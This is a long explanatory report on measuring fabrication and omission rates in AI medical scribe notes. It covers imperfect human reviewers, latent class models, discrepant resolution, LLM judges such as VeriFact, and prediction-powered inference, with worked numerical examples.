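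Specificity can also differ between scribes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of plain statements and 11% of sound inferences. If a tenth of a scribe's sound sentences are inferences, the reviewer's specificity is 0.98. For a second scribe with twice that share of inferences, it is 0.97. If both scribes have a true fabrication rate of 1.5% and the evaluator uses 0.98 for both, the corrected rates will be 1.5% for the first and 2.8% for the second.

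Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this problem in real data. A language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased that deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was barely better than chance on the first model's answers and considerably better on the second's.

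Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated verdicts with a smaller set of human ones, gave the correct direction but overstated the difference. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and checking whether they differ between models before using the same values across models. An evaluator who compares AI notes with physicians' notes should do the same, since the two kinds of notes may differ in length, style and number of inferences.

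If nobody has tested the reviewers, the evaluator can still calculate the corrected rate for a range of plausible error rates. Edwards and colleagues suggest excluding combinations that the data rule out. Ignoring sampling error, an apparent rate of 3.17% rules out a specificity below about 0.968, because a less specific reviewer would have flagged more sentences than that even if none were fabricated. With a specificity between 0.97 and 0.99 and a sensitivity between 0.60 and 1, the true rate would be between 0.2% and 3.7%. To narrow that range without a trusted test set, an evaluator would have to estimate the error rates from the reviewers' own verdicts.

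## Estimating the rate when no reviewer can be taken as right

When two reviewers check the same notes, their pattern of agreement gives some information about their accuracy. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will rarely flag the same sound note, so most of the notes they both flag must contain real fabrications. A latent class model uses this reasoning to estimate the true fabrication rate and the reviewers' error rates together, without a known correct verdict for any note. The "latent class" is the unobserved status of each note, meaning whether it contains a fabrication. The Dawid–Skene method, introduced earlier as a way to weight Asha, Ben and Carla, is one such model.

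### Counting facts and unknowns

Two reviewers can produce four outcomes for a note: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of notes with each outcome add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. But there are five unknowns: the true fabrication rate, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each reviewer. Many combinations of the five would produce the same shares, so the model is what statisticians call non-identifiable, and reviewing more notes would not show which combination is right.

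*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, of whom 40 tested positive for a parasite on a stool examination and 125 on a blood test. The infection rate was 25% if the stool examination was perfect and 77% if the blood test was. The results are even consistent with all 162 having the parasite.

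Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solve this problem by applying both tests in two populations with different disease rates and assuming that each test has the same error rates in both. The second population adds three independent proportions but only one unknown, its own disease rate. Using a third test in a single population also gives as many independent proportions as unknowns.

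| Design | Facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| **Two reviewers, one group of notes** | 3 | 5 |
| **Two reviewers, two groups** | 6 | 6 |
| **Three reviewers, one group** | 7 | 7 |

In general, *R* reviewers and *S* groups give (2^*R* − 1) × *S* facts for 2*R* + *S* unknowns.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the check was probably not independent because the 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium results.

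### Recovering the rates from the verdicts

Suppose an evaluator divides a clinic's visits into those with clear audio and those with noisy audio. The unit is the whole note. Unknown to the evaluator, 10% of the notes from clear visits contain a fabrication, and 40% of those from noisy visits do. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and reviewer B has 0.70 and 0.98. If their mistakes are independent, their verdicts will look like this on average:

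| | Clear audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| **Both flag the note** | 5.69% | 22.46% |
| **Only A flags it** | 6.81% | 12.54% |
| **Only B flags it** | 3.11% | 6.74% |
| **Neither flags it** | 84.39% | 58.26% |

The evaluator sees only this table. A flags 35.0% of notes in the noisy group, up from 12.5%, an increase of 22.5 percentage points. B flags 29.2%, up from 8.8%, an increase of 20.4 points.

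The reviewers also agree on more flags than chance would produce. If their verdicts were independent, both would flag 0.125 × 0.088, or 1.10%, of notes in the clear group. They both flag 5.69%, an excess of 4.59 percentage points. In the noisy group, the excess is 12.24 percentage points.

Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the true rates in the clear and noisy groups, and let *J* be a reviewer's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Under the model, the increase in a reviewer's flags is (*T*₂ − *T*₁) × *J*, and the excess agreement in a group with true rate *T* is *T*(1 − *T*) × *J*(A) × *J*(B). Dividing each excess by the product of the two increases removes the reviewers' accuracy from the equations:

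*T*₁(1 − *T*₁) / (*T*₂ − *T*₁)² = 0.0459 / (0.225 × 0.204) = 1

*T*₂(1 − *T*₂) / (*T*₂ − *T*₁)² = 0.1224 / (0.225 × 0.204) = 2.67

Rates of 10% and 40% satisfy both equations. Rates of 90% and 60% also do, but A would then flag 5% of the fabricated notes and 80% of the sound ones. Hui and Walter's method always has a second solution like this, with the fabricated and sound notes swapped, and they exclude it by assuming that a reviewer does better than chance.

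The reviewers' accuracy can now be calculated, starting with A, whose *J* is 0.225/0.30, or 0.75. A flags 12.5% of the clear group. Fabrications raise that figure by 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5 percentage points, so A's false alarm rate is 5%. A's specificity is therefore 0.95, and its sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.75, or 0.80. The same steps give B a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.70.

### How many notes, and which groups

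Percentages from a real sample would vary around those values by chance. With 500 notes in each group, all from separate encounters, the margin of error on the 10% would be about 5 percentage points, roughly twice the margin with a flawless reviewer. The estimate also becomes much less precise as the two groups' true rates get closer. If the noisy group's rate were 15% instead of 40%, the margin would grow to about 13 points, and if the rates were equal, the calculation would divide by zero.

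Rare errors are especially hard to estimate. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes applying the Hui-Walter model to 411 American burglary and car theft trials in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict. The estimated share of innocent defendants whom judges would convict was 0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, finds that even 50,000 samples would estimate a sensitivity of 70% only to within about 5 percentage points. The method is therefore more practical for estimating the share of notes that contain a fabrication than for estimating a fabrication rate of 1% or 2% of sentences.

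The choice of groups can also break the assumption that reviewers are equally accurate in both, because noise makes notes harder to check as well as making the scribe worse. If noisy audio lowered both reviewers' sensitivity by 10 percentage points, the model's estimates would be 14.6% for clear visits and 43.3% for noisy ones, when the true rates are 10% and 40%. The error is larger for the clear visits, even though the reviewers' accuracy on those notes hasn't changed.

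*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) shows how the method can partly fail. It used the Hui-Walter model on two classifiers that predicted who earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the two populations. The interval for the share of high earners contained the true value for men and missed it by 0.007 for women. But none of the intervals for the classifiers' error rates contained the true value.

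An evaluator could reduce the problem by running the same recorded visits through a good scribe and a bad one. The two would fabricate at different rates on the same audio, although one scribe's fabrications might still be harder to spot than the other's.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Everything so far assumes that A and B err independently once the truth about a note is fixed. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It was less clearly reasonable for their own example, two skin tests on the arm. It is more doubtful still for two people reading the same note against the same record, because their methods are even more alike.

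Suppose A and B both check notes against the scribe's own transcript. In 40 of every 100 fabricated notes, the only fabrication comes from a transcription error, like the invented chest pain described earlier, so both reviewers treat the note as sound. The model then estimates fabrication rates of 6% and 24%, when the true rates are 10% and 40%. It still estimates a sensitivity of 80% for A and 70% for B, when they catch only 50% and 43% of fabricated notes. A third reviewer with the same transcript would miss the same notes, and the model would fit just as well.

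Something similar seems to have happened in a survey Spencer describes. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, then compared the answers with the registrar's records. The first question missed 2.1% of the people who had, according to a latent class model, but 26.2% according to the records. A graduate who forgets or hides a bad grade in one answer will probably do so in the others, and this consistency makes the answers look more accurate under the model than they are.

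Shared false alarms instead raise the estimated rate. Suppose that, in the original example, another 5 notes in 100 in each group are sound but contain inferences that A and B both mistake for fabrications. If the reviewers flag these notes as often as they flag real fabrications, the model will estimate rates of 15% and 45%.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, found that a latent class model overestimated the share of people with impaired hearing in data on three hearing tests given to 666 people. The model's estimate was 54%, but a gold standard test put the share at 42%. The model also estimated one test's false positive rate at 13%, compared with 40% when the test was checked against the gold standard.

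Spencer's explanation is that the model's hidden class may not be the class the analyst cares about. The model finds the hidden division of cases that best explains the verdicts, and that division tends to make the tests look accurate. With human reviewers, the notes it classifies as "fabricated" may just be the ones the reviewers tend to flag together.

### Models that allow for shared mistakes

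When reviewers tend to make the same errors, one reviewer's verdict helps to predict the other's, even among notes with the same true status. Statisticians call this conditional dependence, and a latent class model can allow for it. Dendukuri and Joseph describe two ways to do this. One adds a term for how much more often two tests are right or wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. The other gives each patient a hidden "intensity", such as the severity of the infection, which makes the case easier or harder for both tests. For notes, the intensity could be how blatant a fabrication is.

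With two reviewers and one group, the added terms bring the number of unknowns to seven, but there are still only three facts. Dendukuri and Joseph therefore add prior information, in the form of ranges for each test's accuracy based on earlier studies and clinical opinion. Assuming independence, they estimated that 76% of the refugees had the parasite. Allowing for dependence raised this to 82% or 85%, depending on the model, and assuming the strongest possible dependence raised it to 91% or 95%. Because the model is non-identifiable, the prior information would still influence the estimate even with an unlimited number of patients.

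More tests provide more facts, but they may not show which kind of dependence is present. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that assuming the wrong kind biases the estimates, and that with few tests the usual measures of fit may not reveal the mistake. Pepe and Janes point out that with three tests and one population, independence cannot be tested from the data, because fitting the model uses every available fact. They needed the gold standard to show that the hearing tests were dependent. They advise against latent class analysis in general.

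The worked example has the same problem. If the model reports 6% and 24%, each row of this table is an equally good explanation of the reviewers' verdicts:

| Share of fabricated notes that neither reviewer can detect | True rate, clear audio | True rate, noisy audio | A's real sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6% | 24% | 80% |
| **20%** | 7.5% | 30% | 65% |
| **40%** | 10% | 40% | 50% |
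| **60%** | 15% | 60% | 35% |

Checks of model fit can suggest that the wrong pair of reviewers share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million data sets in which only the first two of four tests shared errors. A standard graphical check identified that pair 12% of the time and wrongly suggested dependence between the third and fourth tests 65% of the time. The model that assumed independence also tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the two dependent tests, by a median of 9 percentage points.

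Adding a few more reviewers is unlikely to show which form of dependence holds between their errors. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Checking a small number of cases by a trustworthy method would help more. Albert and Dodd's later work, summarised by the US National Institutes of Health in *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, found that gold standard results for even a small percentage of cases make the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

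### Few uses on clinical notes or language models

Latent class models seem to be very rare in evaluations of AI scribes, despite decades of use in medical testing. The closest clinical example may be *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, which estimates the accuracy of four algorithms for identifying pneumonia from patients' records. The researchers first assumed that the algorithms erred independently, then fitted models in which some pairs could err together, such as the algorithms based on diagnosis codes and on radiology. The unknown in that study was whether a patient had pneumonia, whereas an evaluator of scribes has to find out whether a note matches an encounter.

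*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that repeatedly rates whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. The weakest language model in the study accepted 79% of the wrong answers on one test. A majority vote over many of its ratings would usually accept those answers too, because repetition doesn't remove a consistent error. A latent class model can in principle do better, since this language model accepted correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones.

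It is no safer to assume that language models make independent errors than to assume that people do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have had nine wrong labels. A latent class model that assumed independence would assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer on those items.

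### Rechecking only the disagreements

An evaluator who can't trust either reviewer might recheck only the notes on which they differ and accept the rest. In diagnostic testing this is called discrepant resolution. A laboratory runs a new test and an established one on every sample, uses a third test wherever the two disagree, and corrects the results accordingly. The study that produced the 1.47% figure used a similar design, in which a senior clinician ruled only on the sentences on which the two doctors disagreed.

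In this example, reviewers A and B check 1,000 notes from the clear visits, again using the scribe's transcript. Of the 100 fabricated notes, 40 match the transcript. The reviewers disagree about 87 notes, and the evaluator correctly settles each one by listening to the audio.

| | Truth | After rechecking the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated notes** | 100 | 60 |
| **A's sensitivity** | 50% | 85% |
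| **B's sensitivity** | 43% | 73% |

The audio is a perfect reference here, but the evaluator doesn't use it to check the 879 notes that both reviewers passed, about 41 of which contain fabrications.

Statisticians argued about discrepant resolution in the 1990s. Its defenders reasonably argued that if the established test is poor, treating it as the truth is also misleading, because a good new test is marked wrong whenever it corrects the old one. Some therefore saw rechecking as the less bad option. Critics replied that the procedure favours the tests it evaluates. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the procedure usually overestimates a test's performance, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of the tests.

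The US Food and Drug Administration agreed with the critics. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), it tells manufacturers not to calculate sensitivity and specificity from results corrected in this way, even if the third test is a true reference standard. Rechecking disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. In the example, B is right about 53 of the 87 disputed notes and A about 34.

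Some researchers now recheck disagreements without changing the results. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and the established test in 31. The researchers reported these counts but did not reclassify any result, because the third test had its own limitations. Walter and Irwig likewise warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right.

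The FDA's remedy is to also apply the reference standard to a sample of the cases where the reviewers agree. Suppose the evaluator listens to the audio for all 121 notes that at least one reviewer flagged, and finds that 59 contain a fabrication. The evaluator also checks 100 of the 879 unflagged notes, chosen at random, and finds 5 more. If 5% of all the unflagged notes contain a fabrication, that adds about 44, for a rate of 10.3% among the 1,000 notes. Using the 95% interval for the 5 in 100, the overall rate is between 7.8% and 15.7%. A latent class model that assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would have predicted fewer than one fabrication in those 100 notes, so the sample also shows that the reviewers tend to miss the same fabrications.

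### Composite references and ranges

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect sources under a fixed rule. For example, the rule could accept a spoken statement only if the audio supports it, an examination finding only if the video or the clinician's same-day answer supports it, and a past diagnosis only if it appears in the chart. The earlier estimate of 1.3% used a simple composite of the audio and the clinician's answers.

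A composite reference standard has the advantage over a latent class model that anyone can read its definition. Dendukuri and Joseph acknowledge this, but note that a composite of poor tests may not come close to a gold standard. The rule for combining sources also affects the measured rate. If support from any one source is enough, a false statement in the new note can count as supported because an old chart contains the same error. Requiring support from every source means that a finding will count as a fabrication if the clinician examined the patient without saying the result aloud.

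The FDA recommends constructing the standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any samples, and warns against defining it with a rule that uses the new test itself. For an AI scribe, this excludes the scribe's own transcript and the signed version of its draft.

If there is no better record to check against, the evaluator can report a range. For latent class analysis, the FDA recommends showing the results under a variety of models and assumptions. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating tests without a gold standard, describes another approach that calculates upper and lower bounds for a test's sensitivity and specificity instead of single values. For language models that judge other AI systems, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's rate only where tests of the judge cover the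 system in question, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values.

A range is reliable only if the assumptions that limit it are sound. In the transcript example, an evaluator who has only the reviewers' verdicts can't rule out any row of the table of undetectable fabrications. If a comparison of audio with transcripts from similar visits suggests that transcription errors account for 20% to 40% of fabricated notes, the evaluator could report a rate of 7.5% to 10% for clear visits and 30% to 40% for noisy ones, before allowing for sampling error. The model's estimates of 6% and 24% are both below those ranges.

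## Using language models as reviewers

Reviewing enough notes by hand for a precise estimate takes a long time. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements about hospital patients against the patients' records. Each statement needed three verdicts, so each verdict took about two and a half minutes. Many evaluators now use an automated judge for this work.

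### Split, retrieve, decide

The clinicians' verdicts were collected to test VeriFact, an automated judge that checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's record. A language model first rewrites the summary as short claims of one fact each. A search program then retrieves the facts in the record most relevant to each claim. The model compares the claim with those facts, labels it and gives a reason.

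One example is an AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts:

| Claim in the summary | What the retrieved facts contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **He had a history of COPD, a chronic lung disease** | A doctor's note that mentions COPD | Supported |
| **Doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock** | Nursing notes that give a procedure as the reason | Not supported |
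| **He arrived with vomiting** | Nothing about vomiting | Not addressed |

A judge for AI scribes can work the same way with a transcript instead of a record. Most transcripts are short enough for the judge to read in full, so it may not need the search.

Each step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that they showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, but a heart ultrasound doesn't show the eyes. A true claim can also look unsupported if the search misses the passage that supports it. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians rose as it retrieved more facts per claim, and was still rising at 50, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed.

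Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, used a similar judge on the explanations that language models gave for their answers. On questions about patients' records, the judge labelled each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it. The researchers counted only the contradictions, so their method would miss the invented appendectomy described earlier.

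### How good is 93% agreement?

VeriFact's best configuration matched the consensus verdict of clinicians on 92.7% of sentences from AI-written summaries. Fox and colleagues cite a later version of the study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, in which the best configuration reached 93.2%.

As with human reviewers, high agreement means little when fabrications are rare. If 15 of 1,000 statements are fabricated, a judge that is right 93.2% of the time will give 68 wrong verdicts, more than four for every real fabrication.

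The researchers suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, since two clinicians agreed with each other on only 84.7% of the same sentences. But a consensus removes many individual mistakes, so agreeing with it is easier than agreeing with one colleague. If there were only two possible verdicts, and each clinician were right on 92% of sentences and made mistakes independently, two clinicians would agree on about 85%. By this rough calculation, VeriFact is about as accurate as a clinician on sentences. It may be worse than a clinician on short claims, because it matched the consensus on 88.8% of them, barely more than the 88.5% on which two clinicians matched each other.

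The consensus was also weakest on the statements that matter most for a fabrication rate. When at least one of the three clinicians marked a statement from an AI-written summary as not supported, pairs agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%, so all three probably rarely agreed that a statement lacked support.

Finding errors in a whole document is a harder test. In one of Jang and colleagues' tasks, language models searched discharge summaries for unsupported passages that medical experts had marked. The best system, a group of agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, had an F1 score of 0.497 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of flags that are correct.

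### Fabrications are easier to find than omissions

A language model judge can check an invented sentence against the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. To measure the difference this makes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The error was an added or altered fact in 202 pairs and the omission of a fact established by the transcript in another 293.

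The researchers tested eight versions of a judge. The versions differed in whether they looked for omissions as well as unsupported content, whether they gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score, and whether they judged each note once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated a flawed note below its clean counterpart, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on missing content.

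In practice, a judge sees one note without a clean version to compare it with. The simplest judge, which looked only for unsupported content, flagged 84% of the notes with added or altered facts and 9% of the clean ones, which makes it useful for measuring fabrications. The yes-or-no judges that also looked for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes.

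Asking about specific facts worked better than asking whether anything was missing. One method used a series of model calls to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Neither method caught most omissions, and the multi-step method was poor at detecting fabrications, because an invented line does not remove any of the facts on the list. An evaluator who wants both rates probably needs two judges. (Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed the multi-step method themselves.)

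A buyer who relies on a judge that misses most omissions may choose the wrong scribe, because a scribe that writes very little has fewer chances to fabricate and is rarely penalized for what it leaves out.

As with human reviewers, a judge's results on planted errors may not carry over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran the single-prompt method on real notes from three commercial scribes. It flagged 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier review had confirmed no errors, compared with 6.2% of the clean test notes. Some of the extra flags may be correct, because the earlier review used a strict standard for confirming errors.

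### Too many errors, in roughly the right order

A language model that counts errors poorly can still be good at identifying the worst notes. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 52 AI-written summaries of hospital stays by patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. It flagged 262 possible errors, of which human annotators upheld 39. The other 223 were false flags, about 4.3 per summary.

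Even so, ranking the summaries by the judge's count gave a similar order to ranking them by the human count, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. The judge and the annotators also largely agreed on whether a summary contained any error, with a kappa of 0.77.

Agreement that high is possible only if the false flags were concentrated in a minority of the summaries. For example, the published figures would fit a judge that put about 15 flags on each of 18 summaries, 13 of which contained a real error. The judge might have flagged the same mistake many times, or flagged harmless wording in summaries that also had a real problem.

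Such a judge would be more useful for estimating the share of summaries with an error than the number of errors per summary. It could also help a hospital decide which summaries to read first. The rank correlation is less impressive than it looks, though. If most summaries had no errors by either count, much of the agreement came from separating them from the flawed ones rather than from ranking the flawed ones correctly.

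### One scribe, two error rates

In *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, a preprint posted in August 2026, Bergman and colleagues had an automated judge and human reviewers check the same notes. They tested one vendor's scribe on 385 simulated consultations in five countries. Fox and colleagues report that a calibrated automated judge found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without the judge found them in 6.2%. These figures include errors of all kinds, so neither is a fabrication rate.

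If both percentages refer to all 385 AI notes, the judge flagged 94 and the clinicians 24. If the judge's 94 include all of the clinicians' 24 and the other 70 are false alarms, the judge wrongly flagged 70 of 361 sound notes, or 19%. This is plausible because annotators in CliniCIRCA rejected 85% of the judge's flags.

The 70 notes could instead contain errors that the clinicians missed. The clinicians would then have caught 24 of 94, or 26%. This is believable too. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in Biro and colleagues' study of AI-drafted replies to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, though those physicians had no source document to check the drafts against.

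The truth may be a mixture of the two, but the real rate does not have to lie between 6.2% and 24.4%. It could be higher than both if the judge and the clinicians missed some of the same errors.

Having more clinicians rule on the 70 notes would help but might not settle the matter. In a separate study, Bergman and some of the same colleagues asked ten outside clinicians whether a judge's flags were genuine, and the clinicians' agreement (Gwet's AC1) was only 0.24.

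Everyone who wrote the study with two error rates works for the vendor they evaluated. To their credit, they published both rates, when the company could have advertised only the 6.2%.

### Checking only what the judge flags

If the judge searches all the notes and people check only those it flags, they can remove its false alarms but won't find the fabrications it missed. Statisticians call this design partial verification.

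Suppose 750 of 5,000 notes contain a fabrication, a rate of 15%. A language model flags 1,200 notes, including 650 of the 750. Human reviewers check the flagged notes and correctly find no fabrication in 550. The measured rate is therefore 650 of 5,000, or 13%. It is too low because the reviewers never see the other 100 notes that contain fabrications.

The undercount is much worse for omissions. If 15% of notes also had an omission and the judge caught 36.9% of them, as the better method above did, the measured rate would be 5.5%.

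Partial verification can also make the judge look better than it is. If nobody checks the unflagged notes, the judge's misses aren't found and its sensitivity appears to be 100%. In their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues had two clinicians check samples of the errors that their panel of language models had confirmed, and the clinicians upheld 32 of 33. This is good evidence that few of the confirmed errors were false, but it can't show how many errors the models never proposed.

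### Correcting the judge with a random sample

To measure how many fabrications a language model judge misses, people have to check some of the notes it passed. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge checks every note, and people check a random subset without seeing its verdicts. The analyst then adjusts the judge's estimate of the fabrication rate by the average difference between the human and automated verdicts in that subset.

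Suppose a hospital has 5,300 notes from separate encounters. People review a random sample of 300, leaving 5,000 with only the judge's verdict. The judge flags 24% of those 5,000. In the sample, people find fabrications in 45 notes, or 15%. The judge wrongly flags 33 of the 300 notes and misses 6, so it is wrong on 13% of them. Its flag rate in the sample is 9 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate for the 5,000 is 24% − 9%, or 15%.

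The reviewers also found a rate of 15% without any help, so the judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. The standard error has two parts, one from the 5,000 automated verdicts and one from the 300 differences:

√(0.24 × 0.76/5,000 + 0.1219/300) ≈ 0.021

Here 0.1219 is the variance of the differences, which equals the share of notes on which the judge is wrong minus the square of its average error (0.13 − 0.09²). The standard error is 2.1 percentage points. It would also be 2.1 points with the 300 human reviews alone, √(0.15 × 0.85/300), so the 5,000 automated verdicts have not made the estimate more precise.

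A judge that wrongly flags 4% of notes and misses fabrications in another 2% is wrong on only 6%, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. Human review alone would need about 560 notes instead of 300 to reach the same precision.

This simple version helps only if the judge's error rate is below about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fabrication rate human reviewers find. That limit is about 13% when 15% of notes contain a fabrication, and about 1.5% when 1.5% of sentences do. A judge that disagrees with people on 7% of sentences would roughly double the standard error, despite 93% agreement.

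The analyst can get more from a poor judge by giving its verdicts less weight. PPI++, a later version of the method, chooses the weight from the data and would count the worse judge's verdicts at about half weight here. The analyst can also select 150 notes for human review from those the judge flagged and 150 from those it passed, then weight the results by the size of each group.

| Method | Standard error, judge wrong on 13% | Standard error, judge wrong on 6% |
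|---|---|---|
| **300 human reviews alone** | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| **Simple prediction-powered inference** | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| **With the best weight for the judge** | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| **150 flagged and 150 unflagged notes** | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |

Dividing the reviews between flagged and unflagged notes works well in this example because so few unflagged notes contain a fabrication. However, human reviewers would find fabrications in only about four of the 150 unflagged notes they review, so the estimate of the judge's misses would depend on very few notes.

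Extra automated verdicts are cheap. In Fox and colleagues' tests, a judge cost 0.4 to 45 cents per note, or $20 to $2,250 for 5,000 notes. Human reviews are the main expense, and they determine what the method estimates, because prediction-powered inference treats the human verdict as the truth. If Bergman and colleagues' clinicians had reviewed the random sample, the corrected rate would have been near 6.2%, whether or not they had missed most of the errors. It therefore makes sense to spend the money on reviewing the 300 notes carefully.

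### Shared models, prompts and new versions

A judge may overlook a scribe's mistakes if both run on the same language model. An inference that the model is likely to write may also be one it is likely to accept when it checks the note. In the VeriFact study, one version of Meta's Llama wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. Zhang and colleagues used one Gemini model to write and another to judge. Sharing a family clearly did not make the Gemini judge lenient overall, but neither study tested a judge from a different family on the same summaries, so the size of the effect is unknown.

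The risk is greatest when an evaluator compares products. If the judge uses the same model as one of two scribes, it may miss more of that scribe's errors and make that scribe look better. Vendors don't always reveal which model they use. An evaluator can run judges from two model families, but should still correct each scribe's rate separately.

Small changes to the prompt can also alter the rate. Fox and colleagues gave a judge 300 clinical texts, of which 156 contained one wrong statement and none had an omission. When they added an instruction to check that the text was complete, the share of flawed texts that the judge flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of error-free texts from 52.8% to 72.9%. Overall, it flagged 85% of the texts, up from 71%, but was no better at telling the flawed texts from the error-free ones. The gap between the literal and inference-aware judges described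 earlier was wider, but those judges differed by much more than an added instruction.

Verdicts can vary even when the prompt is unchanged. Across three runs of the eight judges in the omission study, the verdict on a given note stayed the same 93.2% of the time.

A new model version can have the same effect as a new prompt, and the evaluator may not know about the change if the judge runs on a company's servers. Suppose a hospital tracks its scribe every quarter using the judge that wrongly flags 11% of notes and misses 2%. The company then updates the judge, and false flags fall to 4% of notes. The apparent rate drops from 24% to 17%, although the scribe is fabricating as often as before.

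The hospital can detect the change by keeping a fixed set of notes that people have reviewed and running the judge on them each quarter. It should also record the exact model version, prompt and settings with every result. If the judge's verdicts on the fixed set change, the old correction no longer applies, and people need to review a new random sample from the current quarter's notes.

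## Why published rates differ so widely

Published rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, so almost any hospital's result for its own scribe will look good next to some of them. The rates vary partly because the scribes differ and partly because the methods of counting errors differ, including how people or software search for errors, who reviews them, and what instructions the reviewers follow. Fox and colleagues give the most direct evidence of how much the method affects the rate, because they counted the errors in one set of notes, then changed the method and counted again.

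### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British primary care clinicians spoke to actors. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits from a public research collection. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received replayed audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and generated two notes per consultation from different templates. In total, the scribes produced 565 notes.

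The language model Claude Opus 5 carried out the 12 searches of each note described earlier. Eleven each looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Of the 13,678 possible errors found, 5,898 went on to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each possible error. Both models upheld 423 errors. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided, and it upheld another 195, for a total of 618.

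These confirmed errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. That rate counts errors of every kind, not only fabrications. Of the 618 errors, 207 were wrong statements, 181 were additions and 143 were omissions. Most of the rest were text under the wrong heading. Confirmed omissions appeared in 15.4% of the notes, so between 15.9% and 31.3% had a confirmed error of another kind.

Allergies and medicines made up the largest group of errors, with 111. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and Scribe C listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

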